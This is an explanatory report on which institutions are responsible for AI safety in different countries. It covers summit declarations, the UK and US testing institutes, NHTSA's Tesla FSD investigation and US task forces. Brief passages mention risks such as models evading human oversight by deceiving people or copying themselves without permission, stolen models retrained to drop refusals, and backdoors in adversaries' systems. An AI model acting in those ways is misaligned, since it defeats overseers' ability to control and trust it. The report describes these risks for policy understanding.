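# Who is responsible for AI safety: the institutions, their powers and how countries differ

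## What it means for an institution to be responsible for AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Since 2023 governments have set up new institutions for this work and given parts of it to older ones, such as standards agencies, security services and product regulators. Companies do much of it because they build the systems and can test them before anyone else. When officials call an institution responsible for AI safety, they may mean that its staff study the subject or that they can take a product off the market.

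Most of the new institutions deal with general-purpose AI, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* defines as models and systems that can do many kinds of task in different contexts. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The developer is the company or laboratory that trains a model and decides on its release. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model is not the developer and usually knows little about how the model was trained.

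### Safety, robustness and security

If a chatbot gives someone working instructions for making a biological weapon, that is a safety failure through misuse, even if the model answered as accurately and fluently as its developer hoped. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the evidence on such risks, with contributions from more than 100 experts, at the request of the nations that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in England. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, and biological weapons are among the growing concerns.

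Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended despite errors, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attack. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes a car while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. FSD relies only on cameras, which fog, glare or dust can blind, so Tesla added software meant to detect the loss of vision and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an investigation summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

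Security means protecting the model, and the computers that hold it, from theft and tampering. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Someone who steals the file has a fully working copy, which they can run on private machines where the developer can't monitor it and retrain until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Testing the model's answers would not reveal the weaknesses that allow such a theft, which lie in passwords, staff vetting or network defences.

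One of these failures can lead to another. A thief can use a stolen model to plan a weapon, and a user can word a request to get around a model's refusals, so that poor robustness leads to a failure of safety. The terms still matter for assigning work, because the biologist who judges weapon risks and the engineer who tests cameras in fog seldom work for the same agency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) divides the field in a similar way, listing the assessment of loss-of-control risk separately from verifying that a system does what its designers specified.

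FSD does one job and is not a frontier model. The public body that oversees it is a car regulator, which a count of institutions with "AI" in their names would miss.

### Four questions to ask of any institution

An institution can hold part of a responsibility and lack the rest. Four questions bring out which part it holds.

An institution has a mandate for AI safety if someone with authority has assigned it the job in writing, such as through a law, an executive order or a minister's decision. Staff sometimes do useful safety work without a mandate, but a new minister can then end that work without explanation, and nobody has failed in a duty if it stops.

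Power here means what an institution can legally force a company to do, such as open a model to inspection, hand over documents, halt a release or pay a fine. An institution can have a mandate without having this power. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the first AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan as technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. They could test a model only if its developer agreed.

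Capacity is the money, staff, computing resources and model access that an institution has to do its job. A legislature can grant an agency a new power quickly, but the agency may need years to hire people who know how to use it.

An institution is accountable if somebody outside it can find out that it did its job badly and do something about it. Courts, auditors and legislators can do this, and so can the public if they can read the results. IAPS notes a criticism that the early institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. Political pressure raises a similar worry. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a US testing centre, CAISSI, that had stopped publishing its research and whose officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

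### Kinds of institution, and the instruments that create them

A testing institute, such as CAISSI or the UK's AI Security Institute, is a government body that examines advanced models and researches better ways to examine them. A regulator applies the law to companies and can penalise those that break it, as the European Commission's AI Office does for general-purpose models. A standards body writes technical specifications, usually by agreement among engineers and firms. These specifications are voluntary until a law, contract or regulator adopts them. For example, NHTSA takes its definitions of automated driving from J3016, a standard of the engineers' association SAE.

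Security agencies defend a country against hostile states and criminals. They hold secret intelligence that a testing institute may need, and they publish little. A task force brings officials from several departments together under one leader, often for a limited time. It can have a president's attention without any legal powers of its own, as with President Trump's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). A treaty body serves the states that have signed an agreement and can do only what they allow. The example people most often cite for AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

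How much each of these bodies can rely on its mandate depends on the instrument that grants it. The table lists these instruments from firmest to weakest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it takes to undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Companies and agencies, with penalties that courts enforce | A new vote in the legislature, or a court ruling against it | The US vehicle safety act of 1966 |
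| Treaty | The states that ratify it; companies only through national law | A government's withdrawal, usually after a notice period | The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since 2024 |
| Executive order | Agencies under the president; companies only where an existing statute reaches them | The signature of the same president or the next | President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
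| Voluntary agreement | Nobody in law, as a rule | A company's decision to stop | The safety pact between the White House and AI companies of September 2026 |
| Declaration | Nobody | Nothing; governments can simply ignore it | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |

Either an executive order or a treaty could matter more, depending on the time frame. An order can take effect the day it is signed, and officials who ignore it can lose their jobs, while a treaty may wait years for ratification and often has no court to enforce it. But an order is also much easier to cancel. An executive order that rests on a strong statute therefore matters more than a treaty to a company deciding whether to release a model next month, but it gives little assurance to a testing institute that wants to hire people for five years.

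### A complete assignment: car safety in the United States

NHTSA has a fairly full answer to all four questions, but its record shows how much can go wrong even when an institution has everything it needs on paper.

NHTSA's mandate comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress passed in 1966 and under which the agency can set safety standards and require recalls. The law defines vehicle safety broadly, as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" that arise from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. Legislators in 1966 had brakes and steering columns in mind, but the agency now uses the same authority to investigate camera software. Congress has also kept updating the law, and the notes to *Title 49* of the U.S. Code trace much of the recall procedure to 1974 and record amendments up to 2021. NHTSA also sets fuel economy rules, and its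 *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists deregulation among its leaders' priorities, next to safety. The statute sets the agency's task, but each administration has considerable room to decide what to emphasize.

NHTSA bases its regulation on data it gathers itself. As ABC News describes the process, the agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and measures what happens to the bodies. It publishes the data and sets national standards for the minimum performance of parts such as brakes, tires, lights and air bags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so even this strong regulator does not license cars before they go on sale. It acts mostly after problems appear. This works much better for cars, whose defects tend to show up as a run of similar crashes, than it would for an AI model that could contribute to one very large disaster.

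NHTSA can also compel information. In July 2026 it sent Tesla 24 numbered requests about FSD and poor visibility (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It demanded internal emails about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", samples of the data Tesla used to train its visibility software, and an explanation of why an update had removed the chime from one warning. For each relevant software change, Tesla had to say whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, why not. Failure to answer fully can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. These sums are modest for a company of Tesla's size, but deceiving the agency can cost far more. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing defect information from NHTSA, as the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) told senators in 2014.

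NHTSA's strongest power is the recall, and its booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, describes how one happens. Staff screen complaints and company data for signs of a trend. Anyone may also petition for an investigation, and NHTSA must publish its reasons if it refuses. Investigators then collect evidence from the manufacturer. If they believe that a safety defect exists, they present the case to a panel of experts from across the agency. If the panel agrees, they send the company a letter requesting a recall. A company that refuses faces a formal process under Title 49. The Secretary of Transportation publishes an initial decision and hears from the company and any other interested person. If the final decision is that the defect exists, the Secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect. The company can challenge the order in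 a federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof.

Few cases go that far, since most manufacturers start recalls themselves. In 2025 they recalled about 29.3 million vehicles in 891 campaigns, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). The agency influenced only 102 of those campaigns, but they covered 14.8 million vehicles, about half the total. Breaches of a written standard led to 242 campaigns. The other 649 concerned defects, so more recalls came from the general duty to fix anything unreasonably dangerous than from the detailed rules. Owners had brought in an average of 73.4% of the vehicles recalled in 2024. Completion is lower for tires and child seats, largely because states register cars and their owners but keep no such lists for equipment. An AI developer that has published a model's weights is in a worse position, with no register of the copies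 and no way to recall them.

Of NHTSA's four answers, capacity is the weakest. Its staff fell from 782 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2025 to 590 in 2026, and money for enforcement programmes fell from $19.3 million to $15.7 million. The 2027 request is for 544 staff, but that further drop comes from moving support staff into the Secretary's office. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy responded that the department had not cut any safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). The agency was slow long before these departures. Global News reported that 26 of a sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 missed the agency's own deadlines.

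The FSD case shows how slow oversight can be. The fatal crash took place in November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage. The analysis covers more than 3 million cars, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. In August 2026 NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of its answers, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By then the case was almost 22 months old, though NHTSA tells car owners in its booklet that investigations generally take no more than 12. Meanwhile, Tesla kept changing the software. Tesla's own analysis found that one update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

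Several outsiders check NHTSA. Judges can overturn its recall orders, Congress sets its budget, the inspector general audits it, and any citizen can read its complaint files and published decisions. DOT OIG (2021) found that the office checking compliance with the standards had no documented procedure for reviewing its contractors' test reports. DOT OIG (2023) found that the defects office had missed its timeliness goals for all five types of investigation reviewed and kept inconsistent records. The auditors made 12 recommendations in 2023, and NHTSA accepted ten in full and one in part. An inspector general cannot force an agency to comply, but the findings are public, so legislators and journalists can ask what the agency has done about them. The audits are intermittent, however. The 2023 audit drew on cases that predate the staff losses, and DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026)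 lists 22 audit reports for the six months to March 2026, none on NHTSA.

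## Declaring AI safety a priority

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at the time. They included the heads of three leading AI developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

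The center, a US non-profit, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and see how many others shared them. The sentence suited that purpose, but it does not specify who should reduce the risk. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went a little further in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, calling for guardrails and new institutions before the risks catch people unprepared.

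In a declaration, signers state what they consider important, while in a commitment they also specify who will do what and by when, so that outsiders can later check whether it happened. Governments have discussed AI at four large summits, and most of what they signed there consists of declarations rather than commitments.

### What governments signed at the summits

In November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intended or not, but did not use the word "extinction". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also named problems of control, meaning models that do not do what people intend.

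The governments were much vaguer about what to do. They resolved to cooperate, encouraged developers to be open about their plans, and agreed to build national policies that could differ with "national circumstances". They assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the companies building frontier models. A government could have taken no action afterwards without clearly breaking its commitments.

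At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which made safety one of three "inter-related goals" with innovation and inclusivity. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the much more specific *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes two abilities that would make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

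The ministers also planned to work out thresholds, the points at which such a risk becomes severe unless someone reduces it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This passage comes closer to a commitment than any other in the four summits' declarations, because it includes a group of governments, a task and a date. But the ministers wrote only of an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration", and they assigned nobody to draft them. The declaration governments signed in Paris in February 2025 contains no thresholds.

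Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the declaration in Paris. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, it promised open, inclusive and ethical AI, and safety was one of several other qualities it listed. Britain and the United States refused to sign, which drew more attention than the text did. The Law Gazette judged that their reasons were apparently opposed. British officials said the text had too little on global governance and the "harder questions around national security", and the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in a letter to a fellow peer five months later. The US government gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and that policies for growth should come before safety.

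Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain was running the first state-backed institute for testing advanced AI when it refused to sign, so a missing signature is a poor measure of how much a government does for safety.

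Malay Mail (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) later put the total at 91. The endorsers listed with the declaration include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel (AI Impact Summit, 2026). They agreed that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the basis of public trust, but the text does not use the word "safety". The signatories mostly "take note" of schemes that the text labels voluntary, and Malay Mail found no concrete commitments in it. Companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune (2026) also describes as voluntary.

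Wider participation only partly explains why some texts are weaker. The most exact text, the ministers' statement in Seoul, came from a group without China, but the United States and China had both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. By 2026 the United States had a new administration that distrusted the whole subject, and India, as host, had chosen a different theme.

### What the priority means in different capitals

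Governments that call AI safety a priority often have different dangers in mind, and some are mainly worried about missing the benefits.

Britain's first plans focused on preventing catastrophe. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary Michelle Donelan compared the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that startled the West in 1957. Officials wrote that people's ability to build powerful systems was outpacing their ability to make them safe. On this view, the government's main job is to find out early what new models can do, including whether humans could lose control of them.

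National security can mean protection from other people's AI or an advantage from one's own. British ministers have mostly meant protection from criminals and hostile states, while the US Department of War seeks an advantage. In November 2026 it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and Cameron Stanley, speaking for the department, described the mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's job is to get AI tools to soldiers "at speed and scale". An official told that AI is a national security priority could reasonably take this as an instruction either to delay a release or to speed it up.

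The European Union bases its approach on product safety and fundamental rights. Article 1 of its AI Act, the 2024 law that governs AI across the bloc, aims to ensure "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights" and to support innovation. The Act therefore treats discrimination by AI systems as a harm, as it does dangerous products. The Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan focuses more on computing centres and adoption, so competitiveness is also a priority for the EU.

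China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to giving development and security equal weight, and its AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and firms should be using AI by 2027 and 2030. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official who promises *anquan* may mean reliable systems, protection from attack or political stability, and often means several of these.

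The current US administration's priority is to win the AI race, and it titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Its officials want secure models, but largely because an insecure model would be a weakness in that race. At the New Delhi summit, the United States said that countries need "rapid AI adoption" and that it would help them with it.

For many poorer countries, the more pressing danger is missing out on AI. The New Delhi declaration reflects this concern in its passages on affordable access to computing, connectivity and training. India's strategy, the IndiaAI Mission of 2024, funds shared computing that start-ups and researchers can use cheaply. A government whose hospitals cannot afford AI might not assign its few experts to the risk of losing control of it.

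These views lead institutions to work on different problems. Suppose a model discriminates by sex when ranking job applicants but can't help anyone build a weapon. The EU's AI law covers this discrimination, the British institute would leave it to other parts of government, and the US centre's task list does not include it. A model that gives expert help with dangerous viruses would worry officials in all three places.

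### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025. The table compares the institutes' tasks before and after, which is a fairly good test of how much such a change of wording matters.

| | UK institute, February 2025 | US centre, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Work on bias | Safety as the stated purpose |
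| Kept | Research on weapons, cyberattacks and risks from the models themselves | Voluntary testing agreements with developers; guidelines; work with security agencies |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, run with the interior ministry | Comparing US and foreign models; looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |

The British institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It planned to test for abilities that help attackers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and loss of control. Its founding paper ruled out certifying any system as safe.

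On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 list of things to test had included bias but not freedom of speech. Vance had attacked "authoritarian censorship" in Paris days earlier, and the phrase may well have been partly meant for an American audience.

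Ministers presented the change as both a new policy and a continuation of the existing one. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of British policy from that day, but Kyle told the UK Parliament in a written statement that national security would "continue to be a driving principle". He also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

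A critic quoted by UKAuthority saw the narrower remit as a retreat, warning that it could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Kyle (2025) addressed this concern in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying that the department itself would now handle bias through its work on AI assurance and a challenge programme that supports ways of reducing discrimination. Supporting such remedies is different from testing the newest models for bias. Kyle also wrote in the letter that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

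The institute's later work mostly supports the milder reading. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". Its research includes alignment, which means getting models to pursue what people intend, and control, which means limiting the damage if they don't. It has also published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a subject on the 2023 list of harms to society. So Britain narrowed the institute's remit and dropped work on bias, but kept its work on catastrophic risks.

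The US change went further. The old institute studied the risks of AI and advised on how to reduce them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as industry's main point of contact in government. The center's tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". None of its six tasks mentions safety or loss of control.

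Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, then promised that AI would stay secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation". Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

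Evidence supports both readings. The centre's list of publications at NIST, the standards agency that houses it, includes joint work with the British institute from both before and after the renaming. The list also includes several assessments of Chinese models, in line with the centre's new task of watching competitors. Its new duty to guard against foreign regulation is more worrying. If staff found a danger that strengthened the case for a European rule, their findings would conflict with that duty.

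In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mission text on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few smaller edits. Under its new name, the centre has drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a user, and published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Much of the government now uses the new vocabulary, but the change gave companies no new duties. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that a department cable extended the vocabulary to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language unchanged.

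### The president's change of tone

President Trump's statements about AI risk changed quickly that autumn. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government would "oppose any form of robust regulation".

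The president's tone changed markedly, but his policy changed less. A president can think extinction far-fetched and still want protection against cyberattacks, and he objected to strong regulation even at his most cautious. His actions also did not closely follow his words. He signed a voluntary safety pact with AI companies on 29 September, about two weeks after the "hoax" remark and well before he spoke kindly of guardrails. Signed orders are a better guide to what a US agency will do next than the president's latest remark.

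### Signs that a government means it

The simplest sign that governments will follow through on a declaration is a named body that has to produce something. Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, Britain assigned its new institute to run the secretariat, and the report has come out. No such body was responsible for the thresholds promised in Seoul, and the governments arrived in Paris without them. The two summits used similar language, so staffing probably mattered more than wording.

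The next sign that a government treats AI safety as a priority is funding, ideally promised for several years. But even a well-staffed institute can lack a law requiring developers to cooperate with it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the British institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warn that its access to the newest models has been under threat. The institute still cannot compel access, so Britain has in effect committed to testing whatever developers choose to share.

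A deadline makes it clear when a promise has been broken, and consequences for missing it give people a reason to meet it. The Seoul ministers had a deadline but faced no penalty for missing it. Tesla faces a fine for every day that it fails to fully answer the US car regulator's questions. The EU's AI Act also sets dates when its duties begin and fines for companies that breach them. Governments rarely accept penalties for themselves, so the most likely consequence of breaking their own promises is embarrassment before a parliament or an auditor.

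On 12 October 2026 the British government announced a set of AI security measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued by the Cabinet Office with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech at Imperial College London the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The plans include changes to legislation and a new incident response, according to Muncaster (2026) in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The bodies behind the announcement already exist and have staff, but a planned change to the law binds nobody until Parliament passes it. Developers' lawyers will want to know when any new duty starts and the penalty for ignoring it.

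## Deciding who leads inside a government

A government that has promised to act on AI safety has to decide which officials will do the work. In 2023 few ministries had staff who could examine a frontier model, so there was no obvious candidate, and governments have made quite different choices. The lead body can leave much of the work to other departments, but it decides which department handles what, settles disputes between them, and answers to the head of government if something goes wrong.

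### Five places to put the job

A new agency can have one purpose and hire for it from the start. In 2023, Spain created the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence to supervise companies under the EU's AI Act, which was still unfinished. But a new agency takes time to get a legal basis and a budget, and its staff need a few years of cases before they know much. Meanwhile, the older regulators keep their powers and may not want to share them.

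An existing ministry has lawyers, money and contacts in industry, so it can start much sooner than a new agency. South Korea gave most of the work to its science ministry. But such a ministry usually also has to help the industry grow, and officials who have spent years trying to attract AI investment may be reluctant to punish an investor. The United States had this problem with nuclear power because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between two new bodies.

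A government can also appoint no lead and leave AI to the regulators of each sector. British ministers did this for ordinary uses of AI in a 2023 white paper, which asked regulators in fields such as medicines, finance and communications to apply a shared set of principles. These regulators understand the products in their sectors and how they hurt people. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even before a company puts it into a medical device or a banking app, when it doesn't yet belong to any sector.

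Security services have secret intelligence and employ people who break into computers. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, has one of the government's largest groups of skilled technical cyber staff. In the United States, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, those that meet the classified threshold for government review under Executive Order 14409.

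The drawback of having the NSA evaluate models is secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that hardly any foreign government would rely on the NSA's approval when choosing AI systems. OpenAI was among those who wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models instead. The NSA also spies by exploiting software flaws, so it has its own uses for a model that finds them.

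The head of government's office has the authority to make ministers cooperate, which is why Japan put its lead body there. But such an office is usually short of specialists, and its priorities change with the news. The Office of the National Cyber Director in the US White House, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order, has a few dozen staff.

### April 2026: a warning with nobody in charge

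On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 organisations, most of which used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

The Treasury was the first to act publicly. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met privately with the heads of some of the largest US banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice President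 JD Vance had questioned the heads of technology companies about the security of their models in the run-up to the release. The Treasury had played little part in AI policy before, but it is responsible for the security of the financial system and knew which people to contact.

The White House got involved next. IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, says officials "hastily" put together a task force of several agencies in the days after the release. On 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to discuss how the government might use Mythos.

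By then, parts of the government had the model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA had access, although the department that oversees it had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was reportedly testing Mythos too.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency with the widest duty to defend others, protects civilian federal networks and helps protect services such as power and water. Two weeks after the announcement, it still could not use the model, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on what the model could do, so the agency had to rely on that description.

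It is unclear why CISA did not get the model. The agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by June, but Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed it down. Anthropic decided who got the model, and no US agency had a general right to demand a copy. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had left in March, and President Trump did not name another "AI czar" until October. No one was clearly responsible for noticing that CISA was missing from the list and asking Anthropic to add it.

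In Britain, the NSA's counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute. This is weak evidence for having one point of contact that developers already know, because the United States also had a testing centre with access, and CISA still did not get it.

In June the president's executive order spread the work across more agencies. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to design the test for covered models together, while NIST, the parent of the testing centre, was only to be consulted.

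In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams saw signs of a struggle within the administration over who would lead. They objected that the departments with most of the government's cyber expertise had only consulting roles, and that giving Wiles a part in designating models put political judgment ahead of technical skill. The first objection fits the clearinghouse better than the test for covered models. The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* names the NSA and CISA beside the Treasury and lists Wiles among those they must consult.

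### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also serve on it, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice advise from outside (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026).

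The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report will also determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Until then, the US government is still working out part of its official position on who is responsible for AI safety.

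Its members bring very different powers with them.

| Body | Its own part in AI safety | Link to the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Houses the testing centre and controls exports | None of the four leaders comes from Commerce |
| NSA | Decides which models are covered frontier models | Belongs to the Pentagon, whose secretary is a member and whose technology chief is a vice chair |
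| Treasury | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Its secretary is a member |
| White House science office | Coordinates the national AI research programme | Its director attended the December meeting with companies |
| FTC | Can take companies to court for deceptive or unfair conduct | Its chairman is a vice chair |

Commerce's absence from the leadership is odd, because its testing centre has agreements with the main developers. In June the department also used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular model, which led Anthropic to withdraw it temporarily. The science office, by contrast, has a statutory duty to coordinate the National AI Initiative, a research programme, as the House Science Committee (2026) notes. Neither that role nor a seat on the task force allows an official to direct another department.

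The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no general authority over companies. In October Clayton and the vice chairs warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents or a "failure to take responsibility". To punish a company, they would need an agency that can enforce a suitable law, such as the FTC or Commerce. Participants discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

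Inside the task force, Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September. Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. On 3 December the six companies agreed with the task force on dates for setting up safety teams and hiring outside auditors, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Getting six competitors to agree on dates in two months is an achievement for a body without legal powers, and it probably owes much to the president's backing.

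The charter directs the task force to plan for threats from AI while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of their regulators. Yet the task force turned to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for an assessment of the risks. According to Horizon, Sacks co-chaired that council in June, when its members included the technology investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which signed the accord. They know the industry well but have a great deal of money at stake in the assessment.

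Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let the six companies set safety specifications through an industry body while the task force offers voluntary guidance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the companies if they alone define safety. Nguyen proposes that a national laboratory or similar research centre represent the government's security concerns, and that outside groups be able to take rejected advice to an overseer whom the task force appoints. The task force could now lapse as easily as the president created it, but the overseer would give it a continuing job after its report.

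### Who leads in Asia

China's lead body is the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. It sets the direction for internet and data policy. The commission's office is also a state agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, so the same officials serve the party and regulate companies. The agency led the drafting of the 2023 rules on generative AI and runs the process companies use to register public chatbots.

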